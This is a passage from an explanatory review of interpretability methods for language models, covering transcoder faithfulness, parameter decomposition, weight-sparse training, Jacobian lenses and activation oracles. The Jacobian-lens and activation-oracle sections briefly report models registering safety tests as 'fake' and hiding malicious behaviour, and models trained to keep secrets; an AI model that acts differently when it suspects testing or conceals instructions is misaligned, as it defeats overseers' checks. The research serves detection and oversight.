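Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. The replacement score is the share of the influence from input tokens to the output that passes through features. The completeness score is the share of each node's input that does not come from error nodes, averaged with more weight on influential nodes. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the research model completes with "telephone", the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.61 on replacement and 0.80 on completeness. Separate transcoders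 for each layer scored 0.37 and 0.78. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 with open-source transcoders for GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama model. The graph can fail entirely on unusual prompts. When a request to write malware had scrambled spelling and capitals, nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace why the model refused.

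Making a replacement model's predictions closer to the original's does not always improve its replacement score. Researchers from five organisations, including Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, published a joint review of replications on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features. One group trained transcoders for GPT-2 further to bring the two models' predictions closer together. The KL divergence between the predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705. Skip transcoders are a variant that adds a linear shortcut from a layer's input to its output. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) found that they offered a better trade-off between interpretable features and accurate predictions than sparse autoencoders. In the GPT-2 replications, skip transcoders reconstructed activations better than ordinary transcoders but did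 not produce better replacement scores.

A more informative test is to disturb both models in the same way and compare their responses. Ameisen and colleagues did this with error nodes in place and attention frozen in both. One layer after the disturbance, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The disagreement was greater in later layers, especially in the size of the changes, and with larger dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation is partly responsible. They compare the graph to a Taylor approximation, which equals a function at one point but becomes less accurate farther from it.

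The graph also omits features that are inactive on the prompt, even if the output depends on their being inactive. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. When the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, the suppressed features are at zero and have no nodes, so the graph doesn't show that the name suppressed them. To find such features, researchers have to compare the prompt with a similar one about an unknown person.

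The size of the dictionary affects which features exist. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, because each "say 'during'" feature covered only some contexts. Features also became more specialised as the dictionary grew. How much a feature appears to contribute therefore depends partly on how finely the transcoder divides a concept.

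### Why a head attended where it did

Attribution graphs, like other methods that freeze attention, don't show why a head attended to one token and not another. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph connects "Sally" in the first sentence directly to the output, but doesn't show why the model attended to it. In a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options, but doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that this gap makes attribution graphs useless for many prompts.

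Their solution starts from the attention score, before the softmax. Apart from a constant factor, the score between a query position $q$ and a key position $k$ is

$$s=x_q\,W_QW_K^{\top}\,x_k^{\top}$$

where $x_q$ and $x_k$ are the residual streams at the two positions. A sparse autoencoder writes each stream as a sum of feature directions $d_i$ with activations $a_i$ at the query and $b_j$ at the key, plus a constant and an error. Multiplying out the product gives

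$$s=\sum_i\sum_j a_i\,b_j\;d_iW_QW_K^{\top}d_j^{\top}+\text{terms with constants or errors}$$

Each term in the attention score belongs to a pair of features, one at each position. Methods that trace credit to queries and keys have to divide each product between its two factors, often half and half. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by giving the credit to the pair. This makes the list much longer, since 100 active features at each position make 10,000 pairs.

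They also need to know which heads are responsible for each connection in the graph. Between features many layers apart, information can pass through an enormous number of sequences of heads. So they place autoencoder features at every layer, which makes each connection span one layer and split into one term per head. But autoencoders do not replace the feed-forward layers, so connections through those layers are no longer linear and may hold only very close to the prompt.

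In the "Aunt Sally" example, the heads that copied "Sally" had high scores partly because their keys contained features for the name of an aunt or uncle. Kamath and colleagues scaled down these features in the keys of 3% to 10% of the model's heads. The model then stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunts' names. They needed fewer than half as many heads to get this result when they froze the attention of all the others, which suggests that later heads otherwise compensate, as in self-repair.

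Kamath and colleagues also used the method to study how Haiku checks statements, such as whether a banana is yellow. One set of attention heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and another set did so when they clashed. Replacing "yellow" features with "red" ones in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The researchers found no clear evidence of the process one might expect, in which the model recalls the banana's colour and compares it with the one stated.

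Explaining an attention score does not fully explain attention, because positions compete in the softmax. A head may attend to "Sally" because the other words scored low, and a researcher has to look for such causes by hand. Error nodes also remain a problem. In the question about World War II, heads attended to 1945 because of "correct answer" features at that option, but error nodes hid much of how the model had computed those features.

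### Which model the graph explains

Šekrst and Geld argue that an attribution graph is first an explanation of the replacement model. It explains the original model only if the replacement is faithful to it. As with circuits, matching outputs are not enough to establish that faithfulness.

Olah (2025) gives a small example in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, a note he describes as very preliminary. A network outputs the absolute value of each of its inputs separately. One input, with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere, makes up 5% of the transcoder's training data. A faithful transcoder would use three features for this input, one for each nonzero place. But the sparsity penalty is lower for a single feature, so the transcoder learned one that detects the whole input and writes all three outputs. This memorised feature gives the correct outputs for that exact input,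 but slightly raising the first number changes all three of its outputs, while only the first output changes in the real network. Training the transcoder to match how the network's outputs change with its inputs, as well as the outputs themselves, removed the memorised feature in this example.

Cross-layer transcoders have more freedom to diverge from the original model, because a feature can write to many later layers at once. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this on a hand-built network with two feed-forward layers. The network takes four inputs, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, each 1 or −1, and detects whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$. The first layer finds the differences and the second combines them. A cross-layer transcoder reconstructed both layers perfectly without ever activating a feature in the second. Its first-layer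 features activated on whole combinations of inputs and wrote the final answer directly, like a lookup table. The original network can't produce the answer if the link between its layers is cut. Transcoders trained with a separate dictionary for each layer found both steps.

The training objective encourages this shortcut. Suppose a feature with an activation of 1 writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers. The penalty depends on the length of the four vectors joined together, which is 2. For four separate features, each writing to one layer, the lengths would add up to 4. The tanh function further reduces the penalty for the extra vectors.

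The researchers looked for signs of this in real models. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while separate transcoders had similar numbers at every layer. In Gemma-2-2B, the two kinds of transcoder led to different explanations of how the model recites the MIT software licence. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the next word in the licence is "sell". Separate transcoders contained features for lists of present-tense verbs, which suggested that the model was using general grammar to support its memory of the text. These features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 controls, and suppressing them changed "sell" to "selling". The cross-layer graph had no equivalent features and made the recitation look like pure memorisation.

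Nobody knows the true mechanism in Gemma, and the researchers accept that the cross-layer account could be correct. The steering result is still good evidence that the model uses something like the verb features. The researchers proposed penalising each layer's output vector separately. A commenter who had tried this on a Qwen model saw little change in how active features were spread over the layers.

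Ameisen and colleagues had described a similar case. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers, while the cross-layer graph placed all the Copenhagen features at the first layer. They note that if the original model has this feedback, the simpler graph is unfaithful. Transcoders may also misrepresent how models add. Graphs for sums such as 36 + 59 contain features that act as lookup tables, such as one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. But Lindsey and colleagues cite other work suggesting that models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry. Transcoder features could reproduce the answer to each sum while breaking up the structure that connects different sums.

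### Interventions on the original model

The main defence of attribution graphs is that researchers can test the graphs' predictions on the original model. On the Dallas prompt, Anthropic researchers suppressed Haiku's "Texas" features and put in "California" features, and the model answered "Sacramento". Šekrst and Geld accept that such tests reduce the problem, because a misleading graph would tend to predict effects that do not appear. They do not think the tests remove it, since the features still come from the transcoder.

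Ameisen and colleagues also tested graphs more systematically, ablating every feature in the graph on 20 prompts and measuring the effect on later features in the original model. The rank correlation between predicted influence and actual effect was 0.72. This is good evidence for the overall ranking, but some agreement was almost guaranteed because attention was frozen in these tests, which makes one feature's direct effect on the next a fixed linear calculation in both the original model and its stand-in. The test is more informative about whether effects continue as predicted through further features.

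The sizes and details of effects are harder to predict. Ameisen and colleagues often had to push features to negative multiples of their normal activations to change an answer, because setting them to zero was not enough. In the sum 36 + 59, suppressing the features for the final 6 changed Haiku's answer from 95 to 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

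Birardi and Paulo ran a larger test on Gemma-2-2B and let attention respond. They grouped the features in each graph automatically, then tried to turn one answer into another by suppressing the features for one city, state and capital and boosting those for another. They did the same for three other kinds of question and counted how often the model gave the new answer:

| Question | Labelled features | Random features |
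|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book with a character | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company that makes a product | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of the painter of a picture | 18.9% | 1.1% |

Boosting the features with the most influence in the graph, regardless of their labels, worked on only 4.2% of the capital questions. So the labels identify features that control the answer in the original model, at least for capitals and books. But the test is weaker evidence about the steps in between. For each pair of answers, Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of features and searched for a strong enough boost, starting from a factor of 20. Some successes could come from boosting features for "Austin" directly, which would work even if the model did not normally go from Dallas to Texas to Austin. Only swaps limited to the state's features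 test the middle step.

### Sparse feature circuits

Researchers can also use learned features while leaving the original model's computation in place. Samuel Marks and colleagues did this with sparse feature circuits, which they applied to subject-verb agreement, for example. Their method uses sparse autoencoders to describe the model's activations and estimates how much each feature affects the output. Because no transcoder replaces the feed-forward layers, the circuit can't substitute a different mechanism for the one in those layers. Olah says a dictionary that only represents activations may be inconvenient for understanding a computation, but it won't mislead anyone about it in the way a transcoder can.

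The disadvantage is that features now affect each other through the model's real nonlinearities, so the connections between them are estimates that depend on what else is active and share the weaknesses of gradient estimates of patching effects. Reconstruction errors also remain. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* notes that sparse feature circuits include error nodes for whatever part of an activation the autoencoder misses. The original model still uses that part, so a circuit can predict the output well while relying on some information that no feature represents.

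## Splitting the weights and training models that are easier to split

A transcoder is a separate network, so it can reproduce a feed-forward layer's output using a different computation. Parameter decomposition avoids this by splitting the model's own weights. Some researchers instead train the model so that most of its weights or attention connections are zero and fewer parts can interact.

### Writing the weights as a sum

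A weight matrix $W$ turns an input vector into an output vector. Current methods write it as a sum of rank-one matrices, the simplest kind, plus a small remainder $\Delta$:

$$W=\sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}+\Delta$$

Each piece computes the dot product of $v_c$ with the input and adds that multiple of $u_c$ to the output. For example, a piece might read a direction for "Texas" and write one for "Austin". It would matter on the prompt about Dallas, but its dot product would be close to zero on the prompt about Mary and John, where the model would give the same answer without it.

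There are infinitely many ways to write a matrix as such a sum. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, proposed three criteria for choosing one: the pieces should add up to the model's weights, each input should need as few of them as possible, and each piece should be as simple as possible. In their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), every piece could span the whole network, since a model might store a single fact across several layers. APD used gradients to estimate how much each piece mattered for an input, kept the top few, and trained those to reproduce the model's output. It recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks. But each piece took as much memory as the whole network, and researchers had to guess in advance how many pieces an input would need. The gradient estimates also introduced errors.

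Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced the gradients with actual removals. Their method, SPD, uses rank-one pieces, which researchers can group afterwards. Small auxiliary networks predict each piece's importance $g$ for the current input, from 0 to 1. Training then multiplies the piece by

$$m=g+(1-g)\,r$$

where $r$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with an importance of 1 always stays, while one with an importance of 0 can shrink by any amount. One penalty applies when the output changes and another when importance is high, so a piece should get a high importance only if the model needs it. SPD worked on the same toy networks as APD and on two harder ones. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, extended it to transformers. They recovered the two steps of an induction head in a toy model, and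 in GPT-2 small they found pieces for concepts such as "golf" and "basketball".

### Why the removals have to come in combinations

A researcher can mark the pieces a model needs for a given input, remove the others, and check that the output stays the same. The result depends on how the researcher removes the unmarked pieces. The table compares three tests on the two lamps from earlier and on a pair of pieces that cancel, one adding 5 to a logit and the other subtracting 5. Each cell lists the pieces that the researcher must mark to pass the test.

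| Removal of unmarked pieces | OR lamp | AND lamp | Cancelling pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | Neither | Both | Both |
| All together | Either one | Both | Neither |
| In every combination | Either one | Both | Both |

Removing pieces one at a time fails on the OR lamp, as it did for circuits. Removing all unmarked pieces together misses the cancelling pair, although removing only one of the two would move the logit by 5. Testing every combination detects both problems but does not reveal backups, because the OR lamp passes the test with one switch marked and the other given an importance of 0.

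No one can test every combination of thousands of pieces, and a random sample of combinations rarely includes the worst ones. If 50 unmarked pieces each add 1 to a logit and another 50 each subtract 1, shrinking all 100 by random amounts typically moves the logit by about 3, but removing only the 50 that add lowers it by 50.

For this reason, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, added a search for damaging combinations. Their method, which they developed mainly at Goodfire, is called adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). The search uses gradients to adjust the values of $r$ so that the output changes as much as possible. It has to use the same values for a whole batch of text, which makes it harder to exploit accidents of a particular input. The training objective is a weighted sum of five terms:

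| Term | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Divergence from the original model's predictions under the removals that the search finds |
| Stochastic reconstruction | The same divergence under random removals |
| Importance | The sum of $g^p$ over all pieces and tokens, for some positive $p$ |
| Frequency | Pieces that many tokens need |
| Remainder | The size of $\Delta$ |

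The frequency term discourages pieces that combine unrelated jobs. If a piece is fully needed on $N$ tokens, the term equals $N\log_2(1+N)$ before averaging over tokens. A piece with two jobs, each needed on 50 different tokens, gives 100 × log₂ 101 ≈ 666, while two separate pieces give 2 × 50 × log₂ 51 ≈ 567. The importance term is 100 in both cases, so it doesn't favor separating the jobs.

Testing different combinations of removed pieces also rules out a kind of memorisation. A decomposition could have one piece for each training example, tuned to give the right output for that example alone, with all the other pieces marked as unneeded. It would pass a test that removes all the unneeded pieces together, but fail if some were left in place, because they would disrupt the output. Since the pieces that one prompt needs should not interfere with another prompt, researchers can hope to combine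 explanations of single prompts into an account of the whole model.

### How well the split holds up

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, which they had trained on general text. They split its 24 weight matrices, with about 28 million parameters in total, and left out the embeddings. The result had nearly 10,000 pieces in use, of which an average token needed 205. They then measured how well the model predicted new text without the remainder and with various pieces removed:

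| Pieces kept | Loss | Share of training compute at which the original model was this good |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed pieces, plus random portions of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

A few hundred pieces per token thus preserve most of the model's ability, although even a small rise in loss is equivalent to losing a large part of its training. The damage is much worse when a search deliberately chooses harmful removals. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of search, 3.8 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues got about 67 when they set all the weight matrices to zero. The output therefore depends heavily on some combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces.

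They argue that complete robustness would be too strict, because a search can add up tiny interference from many idle pieces until the output changes. They suggest requiring robustness only to removals a researcher might realistically perform. That is a sensible standard for editing a model, but it makes it less certain that explanations of single prompts will combine, and they acknowledge that they do not know how much robustness this requires.

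Unlike transcoders, VPD also handles attention. Its pieces often span several heads. Two of them, one in the query matrix and one in the key matrix, capture a layer's general tendency to attend to the previous token. In the feed-forward layers, VPD achieved a lower loss than transcoders for the same number of active parts when each used its usual training objective. This advantage disappeared when both used the same objective, though VPD did better than transcoders on objectives it had not been trained on. To test their understanding of one piece, the team changed its output vector, which altered the model's predictions of emoticons as intended.

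The pieces still interact after the weights are split. They add up exactly to the weights once $\Delta$ is included, but the model's output is not a linear function of its weights, so the effect of removing several pieces together may differ from the sum of their separate effects. To trace how pieces influence each other, Bushnaq and colleagues used gradients, which can badly underestimate effects that pass through a saturated softmax. They say they have not yet explained how the pieces interact at the model's nonlinear steps.

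### Training with few weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained models at OpenAI in which each neuron has only a few connections. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. They gradually reduced the share they kept, and in the sparsest models only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also allowed only about a quarter of activations to be nonzero.

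The models learned to write Python code, and Gao and colleagues tested them on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two tokens. For each task, they trained a mask to find the smallest circuit that reached a target loss when everything outside it was held at its average activation. Each node was a single neuron, attention-head channel or residual-stream channel, and each edge was a single weight. At the same pretraining loss, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary dense model, which has few zero weights. Removing the circuits severely damaged performance on the tasks.

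One circuit closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark, using 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first feed-forward layer, one neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies its type to the last position. Researchers could work this out almost directly from the weights, because the circuit's four main parts have only 41 connections to the rest of the network.

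Another circuit determines whether the model closes a nested list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding text, so Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and cause mistakes. The complete sparse model made these mistakes, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence for the circuit than a good score on the original task, because Gao and colleagues had not used these mistakes to find it.

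For a model of a given size, more zero weights mean smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both. However, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of the same ability.

Single weights are also easier to interpret in these models. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set one feed-forward weight at a time to zero and asked a language model to write a rule for when this affected the predictions. These rules don't explain what the weight does. A weight passed if restoring it only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%. On new text, 15% of nonzero weights passed reliably in one of OpenAI's sparse models.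 In a pair of models with the same architecture trained on simple stories, 9.6% passed in the sparse model and 1.5% in the dense one.

### Small circuits that mislead

A sparse model can still yield a misleading circuit. In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Jacob Drori (2026) repeated Gao and colleagues' experiments with models trained on simple stories and confirmed that sparse models usually had smaller circuits. But Drori also searched for a circuit that performs a nonsense task, completing a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found one with about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate. The circuit for the real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes.

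In another test, the model had to choose a pronoun that matched the first of two names. Drori searched for circuits using only prompts with one man and one woman, where choosing the opposite of the second person's gender also gives the right answer. Drori ran the search 100 times and got 77 circuits that met the target loss. On prompts where both people had the same gender, many of these circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero, while the full model gave it an average probability of 0.81. Those circuits used the opposite-gender rule, which the full model could not have been relying on.

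Drori replaced removed activations with zeros, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages, which he thinks might have produced more faithful circuits. He attributes the lack of faithfulness to the search for circuits, not to sparse training. A researcher who had worked on parameter decomposition suggested in a comment that such a search can succeed by removing important nodes whose effects cancel, like the pair above. Removing random subsets of nodes, or subsets chosen to cause damage, would expose such cancellation.

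### Making attention sparse after training

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, started with existing models and changed only how positions exchange information. They added a gate to each connection between a query position $i$ and a key position $j$:

$$A_{ij}\sim\mathrm{Bernoulli}\big(\sigma(q_i\cdot k_j)\big)$$

The model multiplies each usual attention weight by a gate that is 1 with probability $\sigma(q_i\cdot k_j)$ and 0 otherwise. Further training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the prediction loss below a chosen limit. Because the gates come after the softmax, closing one does not shift its attention weight to other positions, whereas masking a position does.

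The sparse version of GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its attention connections, and the sparse version of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo kept 0.44%. Their target losses were slightly higher than the original losses, at 3.50 instead of 3.48 for GPT-2 and 2.29 instead of 2.25 for OLMo. Explaining 90% of the preference for the right answer on several tasks took 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5 to 97 times fewer connections in the sparse models than in the originals.

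This also makes attribution graphs easier to read. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", ordinary GPT-2 used more than forty heads to carry most of the influence from the "large" features to the answer, while the sparse version used five. Draye and colleagues could then trace which features made those five heads attend to "large". But they ranked components by patching them one at a time, so their smaller circuits could still leave out backup components.

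### Does a readable model explain an ordinary one?

A model trained to be readable could solve a task differently from the existing model someone wants to understand. Draye and colleagues trained one ordinary and one sparse transformer to add two-digit numbers. Both got the right answers, but the ordinary one spread information across all positions, while the sparse one attended to the matching digits and then to the carry. Starting from an existing model, as they did with GPT-2 and OLMo, makes it more plausible that the new model uses the same mechanism as the original. However, the extra training changes the weights, and a similar loss does not show that the mechanism stayed the same.

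Gao and colleagues reply that sparse and dense models may share circuit patterns. Roughly the same tokens are hard for both to predict, and both make the long-list mistake. To try to connect the two kinds of model directly, they also trained a sparse model alongside a fixed dense one, with learned maps called bridges that translate activations between them at every layer. A run that starts in one model and finishes in the other should then still make good predictions. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to close a string with the other type. A similar experiment on when to end a line of code with a colon had a weaker effect. These two hand-picked cases in a four-layer model show that the translated signals influence the dense model, but not that it computes them in the same way. A bridged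 sparse model is also a stand-in, like a transcoder, so explanations based on it need the same checks.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, avoid the objection by using a readable model to test other methods. They trained a five-layer model on children's stories, allowing only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each feed-forward layer to be active at a time. Short descriptions predicted when a neuron would be active with 87% accuracy, compared with 61% in a dense model with the same loss, where guessing would give 50%. Since researchers know which neurons produce each output, they can check whether other methods recover them. Transcoders found vectors with an average cosine similarity of 0.71 to the true ones, while sparse autoencoders reached 0.47. They also trained a dense layer to imitate a sparse one and found that each dense neuron mixed about 150 sparse neurons.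 This shows how compression can produce polysemantic neurons, though an ordinary model may acquire them differently.

Researchers writing in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread hope to do the reverse and turn a dense model into a sparse one. Features that share a narrow residual stream can have large weights between them that are useless or even harmful. If they could identify and remove these "interference weights", the remaining weights might reveal the model's own circuits.

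### Scaling up

*Linkpost interpreting language model parameters*, the VPD researchers' announcement of their method, calls parameter decomposition more or less ready for models that people care about, but the largest model they demonstrate it on has 67 million parameters. *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon project from August 2026 that trained selected pieces of a model, used the same model and the same decomposition of it. The method may also have trouble separating circuits active on nearly every token, because it relies on different inputs needing different pieces.

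Gao and colleagues struggled to keep weight-sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they do not expect such models ever to be as efficient as dense ones. They therefore propose building interpretable models up to the level of GPT-3, or bridging a sparse model to a frontier model only for a narrow set of prompts, such as ones involving deception. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still listed unstable training and poor scalability as the main limitations of weight sparsity.

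Sparse attention has scaled to larger models, up to 7 billion parameters, because it needs only additional training of an existing model. But it leaves the feed-forward layers dense. Draye and colleagues lacked the resources to train transcoders for OLMo, so their attribution graphs cover only GPT-2.

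## Reading activations without splitting the model

An activation partway through a model holds the combined result of everything the earlier layers did, including their interactions. Several recent methods read the activation as a whole, without dividing credit among the model's parts. Some estimate which words it will tend to make the model output, and others train a language model to describe it. These methods avoid the errors that come from dividing credit, but they reveal less about how the model produced the activation or will use it.

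### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens reads a middle layer directly through the unembedding matrix, as if the model kept the same coordinates throughout. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, dropped this assumption. They asked how a small change to the residual stream $x^{\ell}_{t}$, at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, would change the final stream $x^{L}_{s}$ at that position and every later position $s$. The answer is a matrix of slopes called a Jacobian. Their method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, averages this matrix over all pairs of positions and 1,000 prompts that resemble training text:

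$$J_\ell=\operatorname*{mean}_{\text{prompts},\ s\ge t}\ \frac{\partial x^{L}_{s}}{\partial x^{\ell}_{t}}$$

To read an activation, a researcher multiplies it by $J_\ell$ and then applies the model's normalisation and unembedding as usual:

$$\mathrm{lens}(x^{\ell})=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell\,x^{\ell})\big)$$

The highest-scoring tokens are the ones that the activation tends to make the model output, immediately or later. The logit lens is the special case where $J_\ell$ leaves every vector unchanged. Suppose a middle layer stores "season" in the first coordinate of a two-dimensional residual stream, later layers copy it into the second, and the unembedding reads "season" from the second. The logit lens gives the activation $(1,0)$ a score of 0 for "season". The J-lens first turns $(1,0)$ into $(1,1)$, which scores 1.

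A Jacobian from one prompt would mix an activation's general tendency to make the model output a word with the activation's particular role in that prompt. Gurnee and colleagues average Jacobians across prompts to keep only the general tendency. Averaging discards the kind of interaction that distinguishes the two lamps. With 1 for on and 0 for off, the AND lamp is $ab$ and the OR lamp is $a+b-ab$, so their slopes with respect to switch A are $b$ and $1-b$. If B is on in half of the contexts, both slopes average ½, although they are 1 and 0 when B is on. An effect that is positive in half of the contexts and equally negative in the others would average to zero.

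The readings can still be informative. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and "introspect deeply", the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. In some safety tests it showed "fake" and "fictional", and ablating these representations could bring out malicious behaviour not seen before the ablation. The researchers also trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved in conversations without interruptions, and ablating the words that training had added to the lens largely reversed the improvement. This suggests that the model was using at least some of what the lens displays.

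However, the lens covers only concepts that have a single token. Its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the model, and in the last layers it mainly shows the next word. Gurnee and colleagues also found that a few lens directions could express a median of only 6–7% of the variance in a concept's vector. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* distinguishes finding a model's variables from finding the algorithm that computes them, and places the J-lens firmly in the first group.

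### Better averages and mixed replications

The J-lens gives every position in its average the same weight, including positions whose gradients are very noisy. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version called the J++ lens. It groups the activations at each layer into clusters and fits a separate Jacobian to each cluster. It then combines these Jacobians using learned weights, which in practice mostly discard clusters that give poor readings.

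The J++ lens again produces one matrix per layer, so it reduces noise without restoring the context. If one cluster contained the cases with switch B on and another contained the cases with B off, their separate slopes would distinguish the lamps, but combining the slopes would merge the cases again.

The J++ lens also filters out spurious tokens and borrows from the R-lens, which uses relevance propagation rules to calculate the Jacobian. According to *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a public collection of fitted lenses, those rules give cleaner readings in early layers. In Ayonrinde and Lindsey's evaluations, the J++ lens revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either of the other two lenses. They describe this work as preliminary.

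Tests on small models have given mixed results. *J lens a failed replication on GPT 2* found that the J-lens did worse than the logit lens in all 11 layers tested, even on a task where, in theory, it should do better. The replication fitted the lens on only 30 sequences, but using 150 made almost no difference. The right answer ranked around 11,000th in the earliest layer and reached single digits only in the last. *The Jacobian lens*, a tutorial using a 0.8-billion-parameter model, gives a more favourable example. Partway through a French sentence about the season after summer, "season" and "summer" ranked near the top under the J-lens and around 1,000th or lower under the logit lens. GPT-2 may be too small to contain much of what the J-lens is meant to detect, but anyone using the method on a new model should first compare it with the simpler logit lens. *the logit lens zoo* (mischief,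 2026) describes many other variants and points to a benchmark for comparing them.

### Activation oracles

A lens can only return a list of tokens. An activation oracle is a language model that takes activations as part of its input and answers questions about them in ordinary sentences. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) built on earlier work by Pan and colleagues, who trained models to answer questions about activations in narrower settings.

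The oracle starts as a copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains a placeholder for each activation, followed by a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" At each placeholder, the researchers add the activation $v$ to the oracle's own early-layer stream $h$, scaled to the same length:

$$h'=h+\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

They then train the oracle on about a million examples of three tasks:

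- It answers questions about hidden instructions, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate, from activations recorded during the conversation.
- It answers yes-or-no questions about a text, for instance whether a statement is true.
- It predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations. Any text can supply examples for this task without human labels.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. In one game, a model gives hints about a secret word but never says it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. When the secret was an encoded instruction in the prompt, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier method scored 52%. On two of the three secret-keeping tasks, the oracles also matched or beat the best methods that only prompt the model.

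The oracle could answer questions well by reconstructing the original text from the activations and answering from that, as someone with only the transcript would. Good answers therefore don't necessarily mean that it has read anything beyond that text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) argues that this problem, called text inversion, makes oracles hard to evaluate.

One of Karvonen and colleagues' tests avoids this problem. They trained models on the invented biographies of 100 people, then gave each model only a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva", which didn't contain the answer, and asked the oracle for the person's favourite food or sport. The oracles were right about 14% of the time for the open models, up from 5% without oracle training, and 35% of the time for Claude Haiku 3.5. So the oracles extract some information that only the model's weights could have supplied.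 But the open models answered more than 80% of such questions correctly when asked directly, so the oracles missed most of the information those models could provide.

Oracles also give wrong answers confidently, and Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the answers don't reveal a mechanism that researchers could check. *Building Better Activation Oracles* proposes better training conversations, text written by the model under study, activations from several layers, and a stronger injected signal. According to the paper, a better version of the token-prediction task would probably bring larger gains.

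### Natural language autoencoders

To train an oracle with questions, researchers need examples where they already know the right answer. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced at Anthropic, do not require this. One copy of the model, the verbaliser, turns an activation $h$ into a description $z$ of a few short paragraphs. A second copy, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training minimises

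$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2$$

where $\mathrm{AR}$ is the reconstructor. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward when the reconstruction is closer.

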